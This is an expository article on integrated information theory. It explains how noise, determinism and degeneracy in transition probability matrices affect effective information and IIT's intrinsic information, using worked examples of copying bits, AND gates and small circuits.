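# Noise, determinism and degeneracy in the transition probability matrices of hardware

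## Transition probability matrices and what integrated information theory reads from them

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004 and has revised several times since. It claims that an experience is identical to the causal power that a physical system has over itself as a single whole. An experimenter could in principle measure this power by putting the system into each of its states repeatedly, and recording which state follows until the frequencies settle. The results form a transition probability matrix (TPM), a table that gives the probability of each next state from each present state. The matrix and the system's current state are the only inputs to the theory's formulas. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) add in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* that laws of nature and intrinsic physical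 properties have no further role.

Integrated information theory (IIT) assesses a computer by the transition probability matrix of its circuits, not by what the computer does. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) had a basic stored-program computer, made of simple on/off units, simulate another small system of the same kind of units. The simulation was functionally complete, yet under IIT the two systems do not have the same experience. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how to assess consciousness in AI, gives figures for a similar pair. A four-unit network, PQRS, scores 391.25 on IIT's measure of the quantity of consciousness, while a 117-unit computer that reproduces its outputs scores less than 6.

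Every unit in PQRS always follows its rule, but physical devices often don't. Logic gates err very rarely, neurons err often, and engineers build some devices to be random, so the entries in a realistic matrix are seldom exactly 0 or 1. How an error rate affects the quantities that IIT computes from these entries depends on which formulas one uses. Two versions are in use, one from 2023 and one from 2026, and their results differ most for machines that never err.

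### The matrix of a single bit

A unit is any part of a system that has at least two states and that someone can set and observe, such as a bit in memory, the output of a gate or a neuron. The simplest unit with any power over itself is a bit that copies its own value at every step. If it copies perfectly, a 0 always leads to 0 and a 1 to 1. Now suppose that it does what its rule requires with probability 0.9, its reliability (η), and flips with probability 0.1, its error rate (ε). Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2026), in *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*, take this imperfect copier as their first worked example. Each present state has a row:

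| Present state | Exact bit: next is 0 | Exact bit: next is 1 | Noisy bit: next is 0 | Noisy bit: next is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Each row adds up to 1 because the bit must be in one of its two states at the next step. At an error rate of one half, all four entries would be 0.5, and the bit's next state would not depend on its current state.

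The probabilities in a transition probability matrix hold only for a particular grain, meaning a choice of how large the units are and how long a step lasts. A noisy bit that keeps its value with probability 0.9 over one step has a probability of 0.82 of ending where it began if the step is twice as long (0.81 for two correct copies plus 0.01 for two flips that cancel).

### Setting the states, and why watching is not enough

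If the exact bit is at 1 and somebody only watches it, it will stay at 1 and the row for 0 will stay empty. To fill that row, somebody has to force the bit to 0 and record what it does next. IIT expresses this with the "do" operator of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Each entry is the probability of a next state given that someone has *put* the system into the present state.

Observing a system without intervening can also mislead. Suppose a unit C holds its value and sends copies of it to two other units, A and B. An observer who records only A and B will find that A's present value predicts B's next value perfectly. But A has no effect on B, because if A is forced to the opposite value while C is left alone, B does not change. Integrated information theory is about causal power, so it needs the result of the intervention.

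Nobody fills in a large matrix this way. A system of n binary units has 2ⁿ states, so the 117-unit computer has more than 10³⁵, each needing many repetitions. Researchers instead write the matrix down from the rule that each unit follows, with an optional error rate. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) stress in *Integrated information theory* that nobody has computed the theory's quantities on any real physical system, only on toy models of a few binary units. They are right, so every score for "hardware" is a score for an idealised circuit.

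### Equal weights and separate errors

To determine whether the present state makes a difference, IIT needs a baseline, the probability of a given next state if the present state could be anything. The formulas calculate it by averaging that next state's column, with every row weighted equally. For the copying bit, exact or noisy, the baseline for 1 is one half.

Weighting every row of the matrix equally is a choice. A memory bit may spend nearly all its time at 0, and a statistician would weight the rows by how often each state occurs. Albantakis and colleagues reject this because the measure should not depend on what an observer happened to record. Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2023), in *System Integrated Information*, argue that only a uniform distribution over the states one sets captures a system's full causal power. As a result, an idle chip and a busy chip of the same design have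 the same matrix and baselines.

Barrett and colleagues point out that equal weights require a finite list of states, whereas a quantity such as a neuron's membrane voltage varies continuously without precise bounds. They also point out that if what happens next depends on the past as well as the present, the present state alone does not determine a row of the matrix. They argue that brain dynamics have this kind of memory at the grains researchers normally use, and that the theory therefore yields no output for brains.

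Clocked digital circuits avoid the second difficulty for at least one grain. If the description includes every register, the next contents depend only on the present contents, though omitting a register brings back the memory problem. But IIT also requires a search over all grains for the one with the highest score, and a single ill-defined grain is enough to leave that search without a proper answer, even when the circuit's matrix at the register grain is sound.

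The last assumption is that, given the present state of the whole system, each unit's next state is independent of the others', so multiplying the units' separate probabilities gives each row of the matrix. Two copying bits of reliability 0.9, both at 1, go to 11 with probability 0.81, to 10 and 01 with 0.09 each, and to 00 with 0.01. If a shared power glitch instead makes both fail together, 11 leads to 11 with probability 0.9 and to 00 with 0.1. Each bit taken alone is as reliable as before, but the product rule gives the wrong row, and such a matrix is not valid in IIT. The modeller has to include the source of the glitch as a separate unit.

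PyPhi's *Transition probability matrix conventions*, the documentation of the software that IIT researchers use, also describes a compact form that independence makes possible. For each present state, it lists the probability that each unit will be ON next. For four units that is 64 numbers instead of 256.

### Forwards along a row, backwards up a column

IIT analyzes both what a system's current state brings about and what brought that state about. The first can be read from the matrix row for the current state. For the noisy bit at 1, that row gives a probability of 0.9 that the next state is 1, against a baseline of 0.5. IIT's formulas use both this probability and its ratio to the baseline.

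The second answer lies in a column, and here the copying bit is too simple to show the difficulty. Take two units, A and B, each of which turns to 1 only if both are now 1 (an AND gate). With exact units the matrix is this:

| Present state (A, B) | Next 00 | Next 01 | Next 10 | Next 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

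Suppose the system is at 00. The row for 00 gives 00 as the next state with probability 1. The column for 00 contains three 1s, which add up to 3 and so cannot be the probabilities of the three possible previous states. Those probabilities come from Bayes' rule. Because every earlier state starts with equal weight, the rule reduces to dividing each entry by the column's total, which gives each of the three states a probability of one third. A deterministic system can therefore have a certain future and an uncertain past, a feature called degeneracy in IIT.

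Noise, by contrast, can change the forward probabilities while barely changing the probabilities of past states. If both units have a reliability of 0.9, the probability that 00 leads to 00 drops from 1 to 0.81, but the probability of each of the three likely pasts only drops from 0.333 to 0.332. Without noise, the column for 01 is all zeros because no state leads to 01, so if someone sets the system to 01 by hand, Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. With noise, all four entries in that column become 0.09, and every past is equally likely.

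The formulas for causes use the backward probability only as a weight. The ratio beside it uses forward probabilities, dividing the probability that the supposed cause would produce the present state by the average probability of that state. For the exact AND pair at 00, these probabilities are 1 and 0.75.

When the candidate is only part of a larger system, Albantakis and colleagues hold the remaining units at their current values to find effects. To find causes, they weight the possible earlier values of those units by how well each accounts for the present state. A few months earlier, Marshall and colleagues had held the remaining units at their current values for both causes and effects.

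### The whole against its parts

A matrix can describe units that do not affect one another, and IIT does not count such a collection as one thing. It tests for this with the system integrated information, φ_s. One divides the units into parts and cuts the connections into or out of each part by replacing every signal that crosses the cut with a fair coin flip. Then one recalculates how strongly the system still leads to its favoured effect state, and how strongly its favoured cause state leads to the present one. The loss measures what the parts could not do separately. Larger cuts cause larger losses simply because they sever more connections, so the search for the weakest cut divides each loss by the number of connections that the cut could sever. φ_s is the undivided loss at the weakest cut, on the cause side or the effect side, whichever is smaller. If some cut causes no loss, φ_s is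 zero.

This test needs the whole matrix, as an example from Tanabe (2026), *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy*, shows. Two networks each have three units that copy with reliability 0.75, and all the units are at 1. In one network the units form a ring, each copying its neighbour. In the other, two units copy each other and the third copies itself. The two networks have identical rows for state 111, because every unit is copying a 1 whichever unit it copies from. But the ring has a φ_s of about 0.49 ibits (the ibit is IIT's unit of information, which weights a base-2 logarithm by the probability of one particular state). The other network has a φ_s of zero, because cutting off its third unit changes nothing.

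The zero applies to the three units taken together. The pair that copy each other score about 0.66 ibits as a system of their own, and the third unit alone also has a positive score. Under IIT's exclusion rule, only the candidate system with the highest φ_s among those that overlap counts as a conscious entity, or "complex". In a three-unit example from Albantakis and colleagues, two of the units together score 0.17, all three score 0.13 and one of the pair alone scores 0.04, so only the pair exists as an entity under IIT. The theory calculates Φ, the quantity of consciousness, only for a complex, by adding up the contributions of all the subsets of its units and of the overlaps between them.

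A candidate's φ_s thus decides whether it counts at all, and the two versions can give different answers. For the exact copying bit, the 2023 formulas give 1 ibit, the maximum for a single bit. The 2026 formulas of Mayner and colleagues also require that a system have more than one possible next state, so the same bit scores 0. So does any system whose next state is certain, however many units it has and however strongly they interact. PQRS is such a system, so its 391.25 can only come from the older formulas. Under the newer ones, the four units described at that grain do not form a conscious entity.

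## Determinism, degeneracy and effective information

PQRS loses its score under the 2026 formulas because its next state is certain, but such certainty raises a system's score on effective information (EI), an older and simpler measure. Giulio Tononi's group developed EI, which uses the same transition probability matrix, alongside IIT. EI gives one number for the whole matrix, regardless of the system's current state. That number splits exactly into a part that depends on noise and a part that depends on how many states share a successor.

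### The formula and its two coefficients

Effective information (EI) is the information, in bits, that the present state gives about the next one when someone sets the system to each of its N states equally often. Because this distribution over states is always uniform, EI depends only on the transition probability matrix, as *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) points out.

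The calculation needs entropy, H, a measure of how uncertain an outcome is. One multiplies each probability p by log₂(1/p) and adds up the results. The entropy is 0 when one outcome is certain, and log₂ N when N outcomes are equally likely. Let pᵢ be the matrix row for state i, and let p̄ be the average of all N rows. Klein and Hoel (2019), in *Uncertainty and causal emergence in complex networks*, write EI in this form:

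EI = H(p̄) − average of H(pᵢ)

H(p̄) measures how varied the next states are over all the settings. The average of H(pᵢ) measures the noise, which is how much of that variety remains once one knows the present state. The difference is the variety that the present state accounts for.

Dividing each entropy by its maximum gives two coefficients between 0 and 1:

determinism = 1 − (average of H(pᵢ)) / log₂ N

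degeneracy = 1 − H(p̄) / log₂ N

If one subtracts degeneracy from determinism, the 1s cancel and EI / log₂ N remains. Therefore:

EI = log₂ N × (determinism − degeneracy)

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel calls the bracket "effectiveness". *When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) compares a light switch that reliably controls a bulb with a dial that reliably sets a bulb to one of 256 levels. Both have an effectiveness of 1, but the switch has 1 bit of EI and the dial has 8.

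Some papers don't divide by log₂ N. Klein and Hoel give both quantities in bits, so the determinism of a four-state system can be as high as 2 bits. The values below are all normalised.

### Four matrices

The copying bit with reliability η has two rows, each with entropy h₂(η) = −η log₂ η − (1−η) log₂(1−η). Both columns average one half, so H(p̄) is 1 bit and EI = 1 − h₂(η). An error rate of 1% lowers EI from 1 bit by 8%, and an error rate of 10% lowers it by 47%.

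The formula gives the same result for η and 1 − η. A bit that flips nine times out of ten is as informative as one that keeps its value nine times out of ten, since an observer who knows the rule can correct for the flip. A bit that always goes to 1 has no noise, but its EI is zero because both rows of its transition matrix are the same.

When two bits swap values, 01 leads to 10, 10 leads to 01, and 00 and 11 stay the same. Each state has a different successor, so EI is the full 2 bits. If noise flips each bit independently with probability 0.1, the entropy of each row is twice that of the single noisy bit, and EI falls to 1.06 bits. The averaged row stays uniform, so degeneracy remains 0.

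The last system is the exact AND pair. Three of its four states lead to 00, so the averaged row is 0.75, 0, 0, 0.25, with an entropy of 0.811 bits. There is no noise to subtract, so EI is also 0.811 bits. Determinism is 1 and degeneracy is 0.594. Because of this degeneracy, the exact circuit has a lower EI than the swap with an error every tenth step.

| System | Average row entropy | Entropy of averaged row | Determinism | Degeneracy | EI (bits) |
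|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying bit, η = 0.99 | 0.081 | 1 | 0.919 | 0 | 0.919 |
| Copying bit, η = 0.9 | 0.469 | 1 | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 |
| Exact swap | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Swap, η = 0.9 | 0.938 | 2 | 0.531 | 0 | 1.06 |
| Exact AND pair | 0 | 0.811 | 1 | 0.594 | 0.811 |
| AND pair, η = 0.9 | 0.938 | 1.533 | 0.531 | 0.233 | 0.595 |

In the bottom row, noise reduces the AND pair's degeneracy from 0.594 to 0.233 because random errors spread the next states more evenly. It lowers determinism by more, so EI still falls. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013), in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, intended the degeneracy coefficient to count only convergence that noise does not explain. In a completely random matrix, where every state can lead to every other, degeneracy is 0. Low degeneracy is therefore evidence of a well-ordered system only if determinism is also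 high.

A low EI can come from low determinism or high degeneracy, and EI alone does not show which. Hoel's 2016 paper has a four-state matrix in which each of the first three states moves to each of those three with probability one third, and the fourth always stays put. The matrix's EI is 0.811 bits, the same as the AND pair's, but its determinism is 0.406 and its degeneracy is 0.

EI varies widely among larger exact circuits. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi describe six AND gates wired in a cycle of three pairs, which have 2.43 bits of EI out of a possible 6, three times the figure for one pair. Hoel's doctoral thesis, *Brain Organization and Information Integration* (2016), describes an XOR function built from nine exact COPY, NOT, AND and OR gates, which has a degeneracy of 0.17 and 7.43 bits of EI out of a possible 9.

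### Why only permutation matrices are perfect

Determinism is 1 only if every row has zero entropy, meaning a single 1 and 0s elsewhere. Degeneracy is 0 only if the averaged row is uniform, meaning every column adds up to 1. If both hold, each column also has exactly one 1, so the matrix is a permutation matrix. It reorders the states, so each has one successor and one predecessor. The exact AND pair has a determinism of 1 and the noisy swap has a degeneracy of 0, but neither is a permutation matrix.

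Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD*, arrive at the same matrices by asking when a system can run backwards. They require that the matrix have an inverse and that the inverse also be a valid table of probabilities, and prove that only permutation matrices qualify. At a reliability of 0.9, the noisy copying bit's matrix has an inverse, but its entries are 1.125 and −0.125, which cannot be probabilities. The AND pair's matrix has no inverse, because three of its rows are identical.

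Computer scientists call a circuit logically reversible if its output always determines its input. If such a circuit is error-free and all of its bits are described, its transition matrix is a permutation matrix. Examples are the swap and a pair in which A keeps its value while B becomes A XOR B. Ordinary digital logic is mostly not reversible. Even copying one register bit over another loses information. If A takes B's value and B keeps it, then 00 and 10 both lead to 00, and 01 and 11 both lead to 11. This operation has an EI of 1 bit out of a possible 2, even though it is error-free.

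Walker (2016), in *Perspective on Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, asks how logic operations can be irreversible if the laws that describe nature at its lowest level are reversible. Part of the answer is that a matrix of gate outputs leaves out the gate's surroundings, where the missing information may end up. An AND gate is degenerate when described by its inputs and outputs, but the atoms that make it up need not be.

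Zhang and colleagues also measure how close a matrix is to being reversible by adding up its singular values, which describe how strongly the matrix stretches different directions. For N states the sum is at most N, and only permutation matrices reach that maximum. The sum is 2.73 out of 4 for the exact AND pair and 3.24 for the noisy swap, which also has the higher EI. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations the two measures generally rose together, but matrices with identical rows can have different sums even though their EI is always zero.

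### Sufficient and necessary causes

Determinism and degeneracy can also be described in terms of individual causes. *Quantifying emergent complexity* (Hoel, 2026) defines the sufficiency of a cause as the probability that the effect follows it. Its necessity is one minus the probability that the effect occurs when the system is in one of its other states.

When the exact AND pair goes from 00 to 00, the cause has a sufficiency of 1, but its necessity is one third because two of the three other states also lead to 00. For the transition from 11 to 11, sufficiency and necessity are both 1, because no other state leads to 11. For the copying bit with reliability 0.9, both are 0.9.

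Hoel treats determinism as sufficiency generalised to whole distributions, and specificity (one minus degeneracy) as necessity generalised in the same way. In a permutation matrix, each state is both sufficient and necessary for its successor. The correspondence is looser in other matrices, because necessity is assessed over the alternatives to a cause, while degeneracy is calculated from an average over all states, including the cause.

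### How EI came out of IIT and was later rescaled

Varley and Hoel (2021), in *Emergence as the conversion of information*, trace EI to a 2003 paper by Tononi and the neuroscientist Olaf Sporns, where it measured the influence of one part of a system on another. Tononi (2004), in *An information integration theory of consciousness*, replaced the outputs of part A with random signals and calculated how much information about them reached part B, then did the same from B to A. The sum of the two was the EI across that division. In that version of the theory, Φ was the EI across the weakest division, which was chosen after adjusting for the size of the parts.

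For the exact swap, each direction carries 1 bit, so this older Φ is 2 bits. For two bits that each copy themselves, Φ is zero because neither affects the other. Both matrices are permutations, so each system as a whole has an EI of 2 bits, which shows that EI calculated over a whole matrix does not test for integration.

The next major version, IIT 2.0, used both kinds of quantity. *Measuring Integrated Information from the Decoding Perspective* formulates its Φ as the information between the whole system's past and present, with all past states equally likely, minus the sum of the same quantity for its parts. The swap again gets 2 bits, since neither bit's own past is informative about its present. The self-copying pair gets 2 − (1 + 1) = 0 bits.

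In 2013, Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi made the whole-system quantity a measure in its own right. They divided it into determinism and degeneracy, and used it to compare descriptions of the same system at different grains. Sometimes a coarser description had a higher EI, and they named this effect causal emergence.

In a 2016 paper, Hoel explained this result using communication theory. A transition probability matrix can be treated as a noisy channel, where the present state is the message sent and the next state is the message received. EI is then the information that gets through if the sender uses all messages equally often, and the channel's capacity is the most that can get through with any choice of frequencies. For the copying bit, equal frequencies are the best choice, so EI equals the capacity. For the exact AND pair, a sender who uses 11 half the time and the other three states for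 the rest transmits 1 bit, compared with 0.811 bits at equal frequencies. Moving to a coarser grain changes the frequencies in a similar way.

In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) dropped system size from the measure. They add determinism and specificity and subtract 1, which gives the effectiveness under a new name. The noisy swap and a single noisy copying bit both score 0.531 on this scale, although the swap's EI is twice as high. Hoel (2026) defends the change, arguing that the size term obscures comparisons between grains. Scores from these papers are therefore not comparable with an EI in bits.

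Klein and Hoel had already used effectiveness to compare 84 real networks, and found the lowest averages among biological networks and the highest among technological ones such as power grids. This ranking does not show how deterministic a neuron or a chip is, because the matrices do not contain the probabilities of a whole system's next states. Each row contains one node's connection strengths, scaled to add up to 1, as though a random walker were moving from node to node.

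There is also no proof that EI is the right measure of causation. Varley and Hoel acknowledge that nobody has shown it to be the only suitable one, though several groups have reinvented it independently. In a 2026 paper, Hoel concedes that critics object to EI's dependence on uniform settings, and uses the two coefficients partly because they do not require such settings.

### One number for every state

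EI is an average over states, and their individual values can differ greatly. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi define the effect information of a single state as the divergence of its row from the averaged row. For a deterministic system, this equals log₂ of one over the average probability of the state's successor. In the AND pair, state 11 has 2 bits because its successor has an average probability of one quarter. The other three states have 0.415 bits each, and the mean of the four is 0.811 bits.

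The current version of IIT does not take this average. Mayner and colleagues evaluate only the state the system is in, so the same matrix gives the AND pair one assessment at 11 and another at 00. A high EI does not guarantee a high φ_s. The exact swap has 2 bits of EI, the maximum for a two-bit system, but its φ_s is zero under the 2026 formulas, as it is for every exact system.

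## How noise and degeneracy lower intrinsic information in the 2023 formulas

Because IIT assesses only a system's current state, it needs a measure of how strongly that state determines a particular next state and a particular previous state. In the 2023 formulas, this measure is intrinsic information. Mayner and colleagues kept it in the 2026 formulas under the name intrinsic specification and added a second requirement. Noise and degeneracy both lower the measure, and either can lower it for causes and effects at once.

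### Selectivity times informativeness

For effects, the 2023 formulas multiply two factors for each possible next state:

effect information = p(next | present) × log₂( p(next | present) / p(next) )

The vertical bar means "given". The first factor, selectivity, is the matrix entry for the probability that the present state leads to the next state under consideration. The second factor, informativeness, compares this probability with the baseline, p(next).

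For causes, the formula is:

cause information = p(past | present) × log₂( p(present | past) / p(present) )

Selectivity is now the backward probability from Bayes' rule, while informativeness still uses forward probabilities.

Albantakis and colleagues calculate the product for every possible next state and every possible past state, and keep only the highest value of each kind. The next state with the highest value is the system's effect state, and the past state with the highest value is its cause state. They justify this with a "principle of maximal existence", according to which "what exists is what exists the most". If the present state makes a next state less likely than its baseline, the logarithm is negative and that next state cannot be the effect state.

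The effect state is not always the most likely state. Suppose a unit turns on with probability 0.4 when both of its inputs are on, and with probability 0.05 otherwise. Its baseline probability of being on is 0.1375. When both inputs are on, the effect "on" scores 0.4 × log₂(0.4 / 0.1375) = 0.62 ibits. The effect "off" has a negative score, because its probability has dropped from 0.86 to 0.6. The effect state is therefore "on", although the unit will more often be off. Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge that a system's cause and effect states may differ from the states that actually occur before and after.

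### Why one state and not an average

EI and the measures in early versions of IIT average over all next states. *A measure for intrinsic information* (Barbosa, Marshall and colleagues, 2020) makes the case for using a single state. It describes a person in a sealed room who relays symbols from a source to a target using a screen and a keyboard. In the first room, the screen receives its signal through one noiseless wire and shows a dot or a dash. In the second, eight noiseless wires allow 256 characters. The third room also has eight wires, but seven carry only noise, so the screen shows the right character once in 128 times.

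An engineer who can design a code for the wires would rate the first and third rooms equally, at 1 bit per symbol, because a good code can recover the signal on the working wire. The person inside cannot agree on a code with the sender and must take each character as it appears. Barbosa and colleagues compare this person's position to that of a neuron in a network, and they want a measure that reflects it. Their measure gives the first room 1 ibit, the second 8 and the third 0.008. If the seven poor wires were each right about 78% of the time, the third room would match the first.

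They derive the measure from three properties:

- **Causality:** the measure is zero only if every state's probability equals its baseline.
- **Specificity:** the measure reflects one state, the one with the highest value.
- **Intrinsicality:** joining two noiseless channels adds their values, and joining a channel to a purely random one with m equally likely states divides its value by m.

They then prove that only one formula has all three properties, apart from a constant multiplier. It is the highest value of p × log(p/q), where p is a state's probability and q its baseline. The formula meets the third property in both cases. If p is 1 in both channels, the logarithms of the two baselines add. If the second channel is random, p and q both shrink by a factor of m, so the logarithm stays the same and the product becomes m times smaller.

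The division by m is the most debatable requirement. Barbosa, Marshall and colleagues (2021) concede in *Mechanism Integrated Information* that it could look arbitrary, but argue that if information has to concern one state, adding a random part with m states necessarily divides the causal power over that state by m. This does not follow from specificity alone, because the logarithm without the p in front also concerns a single state, and a random part leaves it unchanged. The division follows only if a state's probability should count directly, so that a system gets less from a state that seldom occurs. The sealed room example supports that view, but a reader who agrees with the engineer can accept the proof and still reject the measure.

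The theorem also covers only the effect formula from 2023. Albantakis and colleagues note that their cause formula is not strictly the measure that Barbosa and colleagues proved unique, because it combines a backward probability with a ratio of forward probabilities. They constructed it by analogy with the effect formula.

The formula also changed between 2021 and 2023. The 2021 paper used the absolute value of the logarithm, so a state could be an effect because the present state made it *less* likely. In one of its examples, three noisy AND gates share four inputs. When all four inputs are off, the effect with the highest value is that all three gates stay off, at 0.39 ibits (0.27 in the paper, which uses natural logarithms). When three of the inputs are on, the same effect still has the highest value, 0.11 ibits, although those inputs have lowered its probability, which could not happen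 under the 2023 formulas.

### One copying unit

A unit that copies its own value with reliability η has a baseline probability of one half for each state. Its selectivity is η and its informativeness is log₂(2η), so its intrinsic information is η·log₂(2η). Its transition matrix is symmetric, so the cause side equals the effect side.

| Reliability η | Informativeness (bits) | Intrinsic information (ibits) | EI (bits) |
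|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.986 | 0.976 | 0.919 |
| 0.9 | 0.848 | 0.763 | 0.531 |
| 0.75 | 0.585 | 0.439 | 0.189 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For one unit, noise lowers EI faster than intrinsic information because EI also includes the wrong outcome. At a reliability of 0.9, the correct next state contributes 0.763 to EI and the wrong one contributes 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5) = −0.232, so EI is 0.531. Intrinsic information omits the second term, and an error rate of 1% lowers it by only 2.4%.

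### Many copying units

This changes when there are many units. If n units each copy a different unit of the system and make errors independently, every next state has a baseline of 1/2ⁿ, whatever the present state. Tanabe proves that the winning effect state is the one in which every unit copies correctly. A next state with h wrong units has probability ηⁿ⁻ʰ(1−η)ʰ, which is highest when h is zero. Since all states have the same baseline, the most likely one also has the highest product of selectivity and informativeness.

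The selectivity of that state is ηⁿ. Its informativeness is log₂(ηⁿ × 2ⁿ), or n·log₂(2η). The intrinsic information is therefore:

n·ηⁿ·log₂(2η)

The number of units appears twice, once as a multiplier and once as an exponent. With an error rate of 1%, the formula gives these values:

| Units n | Chance that all copy correctly | Informativeness (bits) | Intrinsic information (ibits) | EI (bits) |
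|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 98.6 | 36.1 | 91.9 |
| 200 | 0.134 | 197 | 26.4 | 184 |
| 500 | 0.0066 | 493 | 3.2 | 460 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 986 | 0.04 | 919 |

Barbosa and colleagues call the rise in the upper rows "expansion". More units have more possible joint states, so making one of them likely is a greater achievement. They call the fall in the lower rows "dilution". The probability spreads over so many joint states that even the most likely one hardly ever occurs. A thousand units with an error rate of 1% make ten errors per step on average, and they all copy correctly about once in 23,000 steps. EI keeps growing because each unit's reliability adds to it separately.

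*Upper bounds for integrated information* (2023) notes that additional units can never increase selectivity, so for the score to grow they must increase informativeness enough to compensate. For copying units, going from n units to n + 1 multiplies the score by η(n + 1)/n, so the extra unit helps only if the reliability η is greater than n/(n + 1). At a reliability of 0.9, the score peaks at 9 and 10 units, which tie at 2.96 ibits. At 0.99 it peaks at 99 and 100 units with about 36 ibits, and at 0.999 it peaks near 1,000 units with about 367. Cutting the error rate to a tenth thus allows a system about ten times as large, with a peak score about ten times as high. At each of these peaks, the chance that every unit is right is between 35% and 39%.

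Barbosa and colleagues found the same curve in 2020 for wires with a stated reliability of 0.88. One wire transmits 0.72 ibits, eight wires 2.41 and sixteen wires 1.77. A reliability of exactly 0.88 would give 2.35 for eight wires and 1.69 for sixteen, while 0.8825 reproduces all three published figures. They also simulated groups of simplified neurons that send signals to groups of the same size. At a moderate noise level, the score was 0.72 ibits for one neuron, 2.90 for eight and 2.10 for sixteen. More noise moved the peak to smaller groups.

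The collapse depends entirely on selectivity. With the logarithm alone, known as pointwise mutual information, a thousand units with a 1% error rate would score 986 bits. *Upper bounds for integrated information* reports that its limits on integrated information still hold under this measure and under an average like the one in EI.

Dilution also means that adding a noisy unit can lower the score. In another example from the 2021 paper, a unit A determines the next state of B with certainty, which is worth 1 ibit. Including A's effect on C, which follows A with probability 0.88, raises the score to 1.60 ibits. Including D instead, which follows A with probability 0.55, lowers it to 0.63 ibits, even though A's effect on B alone is still worth 1 ibit. A second unit raises the score only if it follows A more than about 69% of the time.

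IIT makes a similar allowance. When it assesses what a group of units does within a system, it compares the effects on all subsets of units, so it can leave D out. The exclusion rule can also select a smaller, more reliable set over a large noisy set that contains it, although this selection depends on φ_s, not on intrinsic information alone.

### Four units with one defect

Marshall and colleagues show the effects of noise and degeneracy separately by changing one unit in a four-unit system. In the original system, all four units are deterministic and each follows a different rule. Each of the 16 states leads to a different next state. Units A, B and D are currently on, and C is off. The next state is certain and has a baseline probability of 1/16, so the effect information is 1 × log₂ 16 = 4 ibits. The past state is equally certain, so the cause information is also 4 ibits.

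In the second system, D follows its rule with probability 0.6 and does the opposite with probability 0.4. In the third, all units are deterministic again, but D follows the same rule as A.

| System | Effect information (ibits) | Cause information (ibits) | EI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, four different rules | 1 × 4 = 4 | 1 × 4 = 4 | 4 |
| D right with probability 0.6 | 0.6 × 3.26 = 1.96 | 0.6 × 3.26 = 1.96 | 3.03 |
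| Exact, D has the same rule as A | 1 × 3 = 3 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | 3 |

The paper gives 1.95 for both entries in the second row, though the formula gives 1.958.

Noise in D reduces the effect information because the likeliest next state now has a probability of only 0.6. It also reduces the cause information because the present state could now have come from either of two past states, one if D followed its rule and the other if D broke it. Bayes' rule gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The likelier past state also produces the present one less reliably than before, which lowers informativeness.

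A single noisy unit thus reduces the system's intrinsic information by more than half, although the next states of the other three units, A, B and C, are certain. Specifying only those three states would give 3 ibits. Including D adds 0.26 bits of informativeness but multiplies the total by 0.6. D would need a reliability of about 0.81 for its inclusion to raise intrinsic information above 3 ibits. In contrast, including D raises EI slightly, from 3 bits to 3.03.

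Degeneracy lowers intrinsic information more on the cause side than on the effect side. When D follows A's rule, the two units always end up in the same state, so only 8 of the 16 states can occur as next states, and two past states lead to each of them. On the cause side, this halves selectivity and doubles the baseline probability of the present state from 1/16 to 1/8, which lowers informativeness by 1 bit. On the effect side, the next state is still certain, so selectivity remains 1, but its baseline probability also doubles, which again lowers informativeness by 1 bit.

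Marshall and colleagues conclude that determinism concerns the selectivity of effects and degeneracy concerns the selectivity of causes, but that each can affect both the cause and effect sides. Because they do not give φ_s for any of the three systems, the example shows how far each defect lowers the intrinsic information but not how much integration remains. They consider high determinism and low degeneracy necessary but not sufficient for a high φ_s, and leave the exact relation between intrinsic information and φ_s to later work.

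Marshall and colleagues also use the word "degenerate" more broadly than Hoel does. They call a system degenerate in its current state if more than one past state could have led to it. By that definition, the system with the noisy unit is degenerate too. The coefficient Hoel uses is 0 for that system, because its averaged row is uniform, and 0.25 for the system in which A and D share a rule.

### The same gate in two states

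IIT's version of degeneracy can change from one moment to the next, even in a deterministic circuit with fixed rules. If a two-input AND gate outputs 1, both inputs must have been 1, so that past state has a selectivity of 1. It produces the output 1 with certainty, against a baseline probability of one quarter, so its informativeness is log₂ 4 = 2 bits and the cause information is 1 × 2 = 2 ibits. If the output is 0, three past states are possible, each with a selectivity of one third. The baseline probability of 0 is three quarters, so the informativeness is log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits and the cause information is 0.415 / 3 = 0.138 ibits.

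The same calculation for other exact gates gives these values:

| Gate | Output now | Input states that produce it | Selectivity | Informativeness (bits) | Cause information (ibits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPY, one input | 0 or 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| XOR, two inputs | 0 or 1 | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| AND, two inputs | 1 | 1 of 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| AND, two inputs | 0 | 3 of 4 | 0.333 | 0.415 | 0.138 |
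| AND, four inputs | 1 | 1 of 16 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| AND, four inputs | 0 | 15 of 16 | 0.067 | 0.093 | 0.006 |

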